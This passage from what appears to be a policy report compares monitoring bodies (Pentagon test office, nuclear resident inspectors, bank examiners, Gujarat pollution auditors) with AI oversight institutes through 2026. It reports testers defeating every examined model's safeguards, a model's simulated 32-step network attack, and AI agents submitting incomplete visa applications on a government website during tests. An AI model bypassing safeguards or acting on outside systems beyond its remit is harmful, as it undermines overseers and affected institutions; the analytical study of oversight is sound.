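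Both accounts can be true. The Pentagon's list covers senior positions and carries a note that it is not comprehensive. The old director was a principal adviser to the Secretary, so a smaller office at a lower rank could exist without appearing on the list. Hegseth most likely restored the office in a reduced form but not Marshall's old post. If so, the office still has its name and some money, but its director has lost the standing that gave it direct access to the Secretary.

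### The report before full-rate production

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has a stronger legal position. Congress created the post in 1983 after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), the scandals behind it included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and failures in testing of the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun. Operational testing means trying a weapon in realistic conditions with ordinary troops. The services that wanted the weapons had been running these tests and judging the results themselves.

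The law gives the Director access to all Pentagon records and data that he considers necessary, including those held by the military services, and lets him send observers to tests. The Research and Development Board of 1947 had relied on representatives of the services for such information. The Director reports personally to the Secretary of Defense, without needing any other official's approval, and sends an annual report to Congress.

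For a major weapon, the process has four main steps:

1. The Director reviews the service's plan for operational testing, which cannot start until he approves the plan in writing.
2. The service makes a limited number of weapons, called low-rate production, and its own testers try them out.
3. The Director examines the data and reports whether the testing was adequate, and whether the weapon is effective in combat and suitable for troops to operate and maintain.
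4. Only after the report has reached the Secretary and Congress may the Pentagon decide to proceed to full-rate production.

The Director approves the test plan and can insist on a harder test, which goes beyond the power to report. After he reports, the Secretary can still approve full-rate production against his advice, but Congress then has a written reason to question the next year's budget. This explains much of the report's influence.

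The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was an early test of this arrangement. It used radar to aim two 40-millimetre cannon, and the Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. After operational tests in 1985, the first Director, John Krings, reported serious shortcomings. Weinberger cancelled the gun that August, saying the improvement it offered was not worth the additional cost. Krings's report changed the decision, though Weinberger was already under pressure from Congress and the press. Soviet helicopters could also fire from beyond the gun's range, which made the gun harder to justify.

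The Director had far less effect on the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon planned to decide on full-rate production in 2019, but essential tests needed a simulator that was years behind schedule. Without those tests the Director could not complete the required report, and the decision slipped to March 2024. By then the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had delivered nearly a thousand aircraft under the label of low-rate production. The Director had reported reliability and maintenance problems for years. The rule requiring the report delayed the formal decision but did not keep the aircraft out of large-scale use, because Congress and the Pentagon kept buying annual batches.

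### The cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In a memo quoted in *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported an expected saving of $300 million a year. Even 96 posts at $250,000 each would cost only $24 million, so most of the saving would have to come from contracts and other spending.

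GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the authorised civilian posts in each part of the office. The totals are sums of its figures.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
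| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Warren's office also cites GAO, but reports a cut from 126 posts to 30, or 76 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in the table. The reduced office had regained 15 posts by January 2026, ten of them in space and cyber work, but land warfare still had only about a quarter of its former staff.

The number of programmes under the Director's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, and GAO found several causes. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. These officials have an interest in a larger office, and GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But GAO documented losses of expertise and access, which are easier to verify than predictions about future weapons.

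The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, managed the test data for the Director under a contract. Hegseth's order ended that support, and the staff lost access to the data for about two months. The Director still had a legal right to all the records during that time, but his staff had no convenient way to find and analyse them.

The services may also be able to avoid some of the scrutiny by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster procedure for prototypes and weapons the Pentagon wants to field quickly. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that only 15 of roughly 110 such projects were on the Director's list in February 2026, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to expand oversight of them. Officials in the testing office feared that the services could use the procedure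 to avoid testing rules. GAO did not show that any service had done so, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these projects.

Programmes can also stay on the oversight list but receive less scrutiny. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* found that a July 2025 list put the Army's new rifle programme under live-fire review only. Live-fire tests examine the damage a weapon does or can survive, while operational tests show whether soldiers can use it reliably in the field. The M16's unreliability in the field had helped persuade Congress to create the testing office.

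In 2026 the office also removed its past annual reports from its website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal because foreign governments could use AI to find American weaknesses in them, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The concern has some merit because software can combine many small disclosures faster than a human reader, but the reports were already unclassified and outsiders could have copied them for years. Responsible Statecraft found that the office had removed the pages listing the reports but that many direct links still worked. This reduced the security benefit of the removal, while ordinary readers had a harder time finding the reports.

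POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the law requires the Pentagon to give Congress an unclassified report and post such reports publicly. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the public reports (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026).

### Statutes, patrons, required reports and clients

A statute made an office harder to abolish but did not guarantee it staff or money. Hegseth could abolish the Office of Net Assessment by memo because it existed under departmental directives. He could not abolish the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by memo, but he could remove most of the staff. Congress responded in its defence act for 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director's duties. The law that created OTA is still in force three decades after the office closed, because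 Congress could end its funding without repealing the law.

A patron gave the Office of Net Assessment freedom to write things other officials did not want to hear. Keeping its reports private probably helped, because a Secretary could read an awkward finding without defending it in public. But it also meant that few people outside the Secretary's circle knew what the office had contributed and could argue for it when he turned against it.

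OTA had far more clients, but this did not save it either. Many committees found its reports useful, but no committee depended on them. DOT&E has a smaller group of regular readers in Congress, but they vote on the weapons it tests and use its findings to question the Pentagon. After the 2025 cuts, they asked GAO for an audit and legislated on the budget. Having a second client seems to help most when that client has its own decision to make and can put pressure on the first.

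The required report gave DOT&E the strongest protection because the Pentagon cannot buy major weapons in quantity without it. DOT&E cannot give orders, but the requirement makes the line command wait for its finding. This works best when leaders have not already committed themselves to the weapon. Weinberger could still abandon the Sergeant York at a tolerable cost, whereas by 2024 several air forces depended on the F-35. The Pentagon can also weaken the requirement without changing the law, by moving a project outside the category that needs a report or by giving the Director too few people to examine the evidence thoroughly.

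## Resident monitors in nuclear plants and banks, and who pays auditors

The Pentagon's testing office temporarily lost its test data in 2025 because it relied on a contractor to manage them. Monitors who work inside the organisation they watch depend less on contractors for their data. American nuclear and banking regulators have placed staff inside plants and banks for decades. These staff do not run the plant or the bank, but they work for agencies that can punish it, so they have much stronger backing than the advisory offices of the Navy or Congress had. An experiment in India tested whether pollution auditors, who were also backed by a regulator, reported more honestly when the firm they inspected did not choose and pay them.

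### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of American reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* dates the first trial of inspectors based at plants to 1974. *Is It Working*, a summary of a GAO review, reports that two inspectors in a trial covered four reactor sites between them. The commissioners approved the idea in 1977 and began with 20 sites. They soon decided some sites needed more than one inspector and planned for a total of 174 inspectors. In December 2022 the NRC had about 150, with at least two at every nuclear power plant and others at fuel factories and construction sites.

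On an ordinary day, a resident inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook and watches staff test or repair important equipment. The inspector also checks the plant's records of its own faults to see whether the company has fixed them, and sometimes inspects at night or at weekends. Employees can bring safety concerns to the inspector. After an accident, the inspector usually gives the NRC its first assessment of what happened.

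Federal regulations, reprinted by FindLaw, require the company to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of its regular employees, once they have identified themselves and complied with the security and radiation rules. The company must also provide an office, for which the regulations suggest 250 square feet, and its employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. A resident inspector can therefore watch much of the company's work directly, while the Navy's Coordinator of Research and Development tried for years to make the bureaus tell him about theirs.

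Inspectors usually live near the plant, so they may meet its employees at school events or in shops. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant staff and requires them to disclose existing relationships. The 2022 rules limited inspectors to seven years at any one plant, but the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, issued in March 2025, sets no limit on their total time as inspectors, so they can move to another plant and keep using their experience. They must spend at least a week each year inspecting a different site. Their managers watch them at work once a year where practicable and assess their objectivity in their annual reviews.

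The manual treats both favouritism and antagonism towards a company as a loss of objectivity. Senior NRC managers ask the plant's managers what they think of the inspections. This can expose a careless or hostile inspector, but it also gives the company some influence over his career, and an inspector who expects complaints may soften his reports.

Resident inspectors do not give orders to the reactor's operators. When they find a problem, they tell the operators and report it to their own managers, who consider enforcement if it is serious. The NRC can order a plant to shut down, so operators have good reason to take even an inspector's informal question seriously.

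Two inspectors cannot watch a whole plant. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) says inspections cover only small samples of a company's activities. Inspectors choose what to examine by its estimated importance for safety, and the manual calls this a "smart" sample, as opposed to a random one. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it relies on accurate risk estimates. If experts wrongly believe a fault is very unlikely, inspectors have little reason to look for it.

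### The cavity at Davis-Besse

The NRC and the nuclear industry made this kind of mistake about corrosion in pressurised-water reactors. The cooling water in these reactors contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Nozzles for the control rods pass through the steel head of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle cracks, water can leak out and evaporate, leaving acid that eats into the steel. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that the industry considered this danger in 1993 and concluded that severe corrosion was unlikely because somebody would detect the leaks first. The NRC agreed.

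On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio happened to find a cavity in the reactor vessel head. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the cavity covered 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of the carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel liner, not designed for the purpose, still held back the high-pressure water.

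The resident inspector had seen evidence of rust and boric acid on the vessel head earlier, during the refuelling outage of 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* reproduces that evidence. Plant staff had also been changing clogged filters on radiation monitors much more often than usual, and tests found rust in the filters. The inspector had enough access to see the problem but did not recognise what the rust meant.

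The *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, from a task force the NRC set up to investigate its own performance, concluded that the event was preventable and that the agency had failed to bring together information it already had. The task force's working notes, NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), record that French, Swedish, Spanish and Japanese operators had replaced reactor heads, and that the NRC never asked the French why. Someone at headquarters had to compare the resident inspector's observations in Ohio with experience abroad, because he could hardly have done so alone.

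The NRC also had a chance to shut the plant before anyone found the cavity. In 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, it asked operators of vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait for its next refuelling outage, in the spring. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order but then accepted a compromise that let the plant run until mid-February. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the anti-nuclear Nuclear Information and Resource Service, called the affair a "missed opportunity" and criticised the agency for dropping the order. The NRC's Inspector General found that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision, and GAO found that the agency's risk estimate was flawed.

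The NRC used its authority quickly once the cavity was known. A letter of 13 March required the owner to get the agency's approval before restarting the reactor (NRC 2002), and the plant stayed shut for two years. Senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

The current inspection rules still make small warnings hard to connect. The company must track minor problems, and inspectors may not keep their own running analysis of them, though they may include them in a review of trends twice a year. The rule keeps inspectors from spending time on trivia, but a series of clogged filters can look trivial even when the rust in them is a sign of a serious problem.

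In March 2026 the NRC voted to scale back its inspection programme. *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the reduction in routine inspection hours at 38 per cent, including savings from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections. The agency justifies the reduction by citing 25 years of safe operation and better performance by the industry. It is keeping two resident inspectors at each operating plant, and they will take over some work from visiting specialist teams. An NRC employee defended the inspections to CNN, saying, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

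Resident inspectors may not always have the expertise to replace specialists. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a critic of the agency who had taught at its training centre describes a recruit who trained on boiling-water reactors and then went to a plant with a pressurised-water reactor. Vacancies are another problem. The NRC reported that seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent staffing in 2025, though this was an improvement on previous years.

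Resident inspectors can notice things that no written rule tells a company to report, which would help with a technology whose standards are unsettled. But they mostly check a plant against a detailed licence and rules that the NRC has developed over decades, and a reactor's design changes slowly. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had all these advantages and still missed the significance of rust. Monitors of a newer technology would have fewer known faults to compare with what they saw, so they would need even closer contact with specialists who follow other sites.

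### Examiners inside banks

Bank examiners work with less settled standards. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered banks, assign dedicated teams to the largest American banks, and some examiners work on the banks' premises. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) reports that supervisors used to judge a bank mainly by examining its loans once a year. In the early 1990s, as banks developed new financial products, supervisors began to pay more attention to how banks measured and controlled their risks.

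Examiners meet a bank's managers frequently, read its internal reports and compare it with other banks. Much of their work requires judgement, because no rule can specify how a bank should manage the risk of a product that did not exist when regulators wrote the rule. People in the AI debate have compared examiners with outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and this need for judgement is probably the best reason for the comparison.

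When bank supervisors find a problem, they issue a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. This notice describes the problem and usually sets a timetable. The bank writes a plan to correct the problem, and the supervisors approve the plan and check progress. If the bank delays, they can issue a public enforcement order, fine it, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers. They also give each bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst.

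Supervisors generally do not publish the early demands. Secrecy lets a bank admit weaknesses without alarming its depositors, but investors and legislators cannot tell whether the bank is ignoring a warning. Hirtle and Kovner, who reviewed the research, found that disclosure informs investors, although its separate effect is hard to identify. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, cites a study in which bank risk fell after public enforcement actions. But those banks faced a formal order as well as publicity, so the result does not show that publicity alone would reduce risk.

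The process can stall before supervisors use their stronger powers, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had identified many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

### Evidence on capture

Economists call it capture when a monitor comes to share the outlook or serve the interests of the people he watches. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision and found that many staff deferred to the banks. He relied on interviews, so his review cannot show how common the problem was across the country or how much risk it added.

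Hirtle and colleagues cite two studies that compared supervisors. Agarwal and others studied banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting, and found that the federal examiners persistently gave stricter ratings. The examiner's employer therefore seems to matter, as well as his personal relations with the bank. Rezende found that banks that switched between state and national charters typically received a better rating from their new supervisor. This could mean that supervisors compete for banks by being lenient, but banks may also be more likely to switch when their condition is improving.

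Other research suggests that the benefits of keeping supervisors close to banks can outweigh the danger of capture. When supervisors closed local offices, nearby banks tended to take more risk and earn less. If closeness mainly made supervisors lenient, the closures should have reduced risk. Rotating examiners therefore seems better than keeping them at a distance, although each rotation removes someone who has learned how a particular bank works.

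### Whether more supervision reduced bank risk

Supervisors spend more time on banks that already look risky, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, who all worked at the New York Fed, avoided this problem by using the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, which have hardly changed since 1913.

The managers of each district pay special attention to its largest banks, but a large bank in one district may be an ordinary one in another. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, too little to rank among the top five in New York, where the largest had $2.6 trillion. Records of supervisors' hours from 2006 to 2014 show that the top banks in a district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, condition and other characteristics predicted. The top banks were the five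 largest and any others with assets within 25 per cent of the fifth's.

The researchers then matched each top bank with two similar banks that were not at the top of their own districts. They used data from 1991 to 2014, with 2,959 quarterly observations of the top banks. The top banks did better on several measures of risk:

- The share of loans in or near default was 0.48 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a quarter. This difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.
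- The variability of that share was also about a quarter lower.
- The variability of earnings was 40 per cent lower.
- The advantages were larger in periods when the whole industry was under stress.

The top banks did not grow more slowly or earn less. They also held about the same capital, so the greater safety came mainly from steadier earnings. The usual measure of a bank's distance from failure, its *Z*-score, shows why this matters:

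*Z* = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

Suppose a bank earns 1 per cent on its assets and has equity of 9 per cent. If the standard deviation of its return is 0.5 per cent, *Z* is 20. If the standard deviation falls by 40 per cent, to 0.3 per cent, *Z* rises to about 33 with no added capital. The researchers estimated that 20 per cent more supervisory hours reduced the variability of earnings by 9 to 10 per cent. This would make a bank safer by about as much as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would.

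The version by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) in the *Journal of Finance* has the same main conclusion. The design is persuasive because a bank's rank in an old district has little obvious connection with how carefully it lends. Still, top-ranked banks might differ in ways the researchers could not observe, such as the strength of their local business. The researchers also could not identify which supervisory actions reduced risk. They measured attention in hours and did not test whether having examiners on the premises helped.

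The largest top bank with a suitable match had just under $100 billion in assets, so the study does not cover the giant banks with the best-known resident teams. This limits the comparison with frontier AI, where a few very large companies matter most. Banks also regularly report bad loans and earnings, which let the researchers test supervision against 24 years of results. A new technology has no such record, and its worst accidents may be so rare that measuring the effect of monitoring would take a long time.

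### The auditors of Gujarat

Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners work for public agencies. In many other industries, firms choose and pay the private auditors who monitor them. The Indian state of Gujarat has used this system for heavily polluting plants since 1996. Its pollution board can close a plant that exceeds the limits, or cut off its electricity and water, but it relies partly on the auditors' reports to identify violations.

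Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the board's help. Their sample contained 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they chose about half at random for the reform. It changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
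2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, so the plant could not withhold payment for a bad report.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

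The old system had produced many false reports. Its auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, often less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples. They reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles in the air, but in repeat readings 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table gives the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

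| Plants | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this to about 5 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the reform, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

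About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off utilities at least once to about a tenth of the plants. If it had never punished any plants, better reports might have had little effect on pollution.

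Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. Rotation alone did not stop auditors from falsifying readings under the old rules, which barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor known for leniency could find another plant when his three years were up. Rotation may work better for the NRC because a nuclear plant cannot choose its next inspector.

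Random checks are much better at catching an auditor who routinely falsifies readings than one who does it once. If every reading has an independent one-in-five chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80 per cent chance of escaping a check, while one who falsifies ten has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰). A small inspection team can therefore discourage routine falsification, provided that somebody punishes it.

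Other industries could assign auditors at random and pay them from a central pool even while experts disagree about what counts as safe. But random assignment requires enough qualified auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, whereas only a few groups may be able to evaluate a new technology.

The repeat checks would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, the auditor and the engineer measured the same pollutant in the same way, so a large gap between their readings usually meant that one was wrong. Two evaluators of a new technology might disagree because they had honestly chosen different tests. A checker could still find out whether an evaluator ran the tests he claimed and reported the results correctly. But paying evaluators to agree with the checker about how dangerous the technology is would discourage them from reporting a danger the checker had missed.

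## Government offices that watch AI, 2021 to December 2026

Gujarat's pollution board could check its auditors because everybody agreed on what to measure. In 2021 governments had few agreed measures of AI and mostly learned about it by convening experts when a problem arose. Britain and the United States have since set up testing institutes that depend on the consent of AI companies. The European Union has an office that can demand information and impose fines. In October 2026 President Donald Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under four senior officials.

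### The 2021 proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) argued that governments should measure AI continuously, much as they measure inflation or traffic. Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote the paper.

Whittlestone and Clark's model was a 2019 test by NIST, the US government's measurement agency, which evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in how well they worked for different demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests to run continuously, because companies keep changing their systems after release. They also wanted officials to count research papers by field and country, follow scores on standard tests, and find out who was using large amounts of computing power. Language models trained with more computing power tended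 to be more capable, so tracking its use could give a government early notice of which companies were likely to release powerful systems.

Government staff would choose the questions and keep the data and software, while universities and contractors did some of the work. The proposal has no cost estimate. The smallest version would fund extra projects in teams that already did similar work, and the largest would create a new department. Whittlestone and Clark recommended starting with small pilots that answered a question some department had already asked, because they feared that a government would otherwise create a measurement body with no connection to policymakers. The US Office of Technology Assessment had a similar weakness, since many committees read its reports but none had to wait for them.

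Under the proposal, governments would test only what an ordinary customer could buy and would not seek companies' private information. This suited Clark's employer, although he and Whittlestone warned that if governments did nothing, industry would pay for measurements that served its own interests. The limit on access matters more now than in 2021 because testing products on sale cannot cover internal deployment or models still in training.

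In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, compared what British officials were tracking about AI with what they would need to know. It found that they had little information about how private companies developed their largest models or how people used those models. It recommended that the government pilot arrangements for developers to share such information, including notice of large training runs.

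### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government soon set up a body with much better access than Whittlestone and Clark had proposed, but a narrower subject. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million in funding, and became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament defines its duties or gives it rights over companies. After the 2024 election ministers talked of making it an independent statutory body, but Parliament has not passed such a law.

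The institute says it has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government. These memoranda are statements of intent to cooperate and are not legally binding.

Before a release, a company typically gives the institute access to a nearly finished model. Sometimes it also provides a version with fewer safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The staff test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how long it can work without human help, and how hard its safeguards are to defeat. The institute sends its findings to the company but does not certify any model as safe. The company decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it anyway.

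It also cannot insist on more time, a particular checkpoint or the company's own test results. Companies were slow to cooperate. In April 2024, five months after leading companies endorsed pre-release testing at the Bletchley Park summit, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access. Access has improved a great deal since then without any change in the law. Companies may cooperate because they want a government's technical help or don't want to look like the only one refusing, but either motive could weaken.

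The institute chooses what to publish within the terms of its agreements, and it withholds details that would help an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled results from more than 30 models, mostly without naming them. The testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined, although on one measure this took them about 40 times longer with a newer model than with one released six months earlier. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for Congress by Harris and Cho, drew on the report in discussing the limitations of frontier models. Companies can tolerate publication more easily when results are pooled, but legislators cannot use pooled results to decide which company to question.

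### An evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the institute did publish results for a named model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had found the model unexpectedly good at hacking and, according to Breaking Defense (2026), voluntarily delayed its publication and shared a preview with organisations that defend computer networks. The institute's tests let the public check Anthropic's account, which some people suspected was advertising.

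Some of the tests were puzzles in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles. A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to complete control. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

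Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore showed that Mythos could carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network, but not how it would perform against a good security team.

Anthropic had restricted access to the model before the institute published, so the evaluation did not cause the restriction. The evaluation's effect on policy is harder to judge. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on government access to advanced models before their release. The law firm King & Spalding's briefing *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* links the order to growing attention to what such models can do in cyberattacks. The British results contributed to that attention, but American officials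 also had Anthropic's findings and tests by their own agencies.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023. In June 2025 Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a stronger focus on national security and on American industry's interests abroad. He could make these changes by announcement because no statute established the institute or fixed its mission. It has had much less money than its British counterpart, with Congress providing up to $10 million for it in 2024.

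The centre signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. Like the British institute, it often receives versions with reduced safeguards and cannot make a company submit a model or wait for the results. Since the change of name, its most detailed public reports have been about Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, that anybody can download. The centre can test and write about those models without any company's permission, but if it published an unfavourable report on an American partner, it could lose access to that partner's next model.

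The June order gave other agencies a large part in this work. SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing* describes a central role for the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks. The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and decides which repairs are most urgent. The order also bars the government from requiring developers to get a licence or clearance before releasing a model.

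An earlier version of Trump's AI order gave the government 90 days to review a new model. Trump rejected it hours before a planned ceremony in May, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios reported that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Trump's adviser David Sacks all spoke with him shortly beforehand, and one of its sources said Sacks "hated" the order. The final version cut the review period to 30 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

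A company can ignore even those 30 days, so the order gives the testers no power to delay a release. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline but would not tell reporters whether they would publish it. A developer that missed the private briefing would then have had to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to take part.

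### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, founded in 2024, is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act through the Office to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

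The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. A company can also be fined for refusing to provide information or for supplying misleading information. The British and American institutes can only complain if a company refuses, and complaining may make it less willing to cooperate next time.

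The Act also created a panel of independent scientists that is close to a monitoring staff. The panel cannot give companies orders, but if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the Office, which has that power.

The European AI Office's powers are too new to have much of a record, and its staff of a little more than a hundred has many other duties under the AI Act. The Act concerns models that companies place on the European market, so it gives the Office less influence over a model that an American developer is still using only in its own laboratories, and most of the largest developers are American.

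### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after he and executives from six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, and he had just ordered federal agencies to use it where the law allowed. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reprints his post, which gave the Force the job of coordinating the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect its citizens. Four officials would lead it:

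- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management

They would report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Force had to deal with its first case before its charter was written. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing a New York Times report, says that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems, and on 9 October Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) reported that the White House was demanding that companies report such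 events. The Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) described this as the new body's first action.

Calling this a mandate probably overstated its legal force. The charter asks the Force to consider whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. The leaders were warning companies about late reports before they had settled what companies had to report, to whom and how soon.

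The Force adopted the charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, both count its 120 days from that date, which would make its report due on 12 February 2027. The report is to cover AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth are also members.

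The task force divided its work among three committees at its first meeting. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a separate group on carrying out the accord. Michael's committee is supposed to develop a system for AI companies to send the government early warnings and regular notices of breaches and other failures. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

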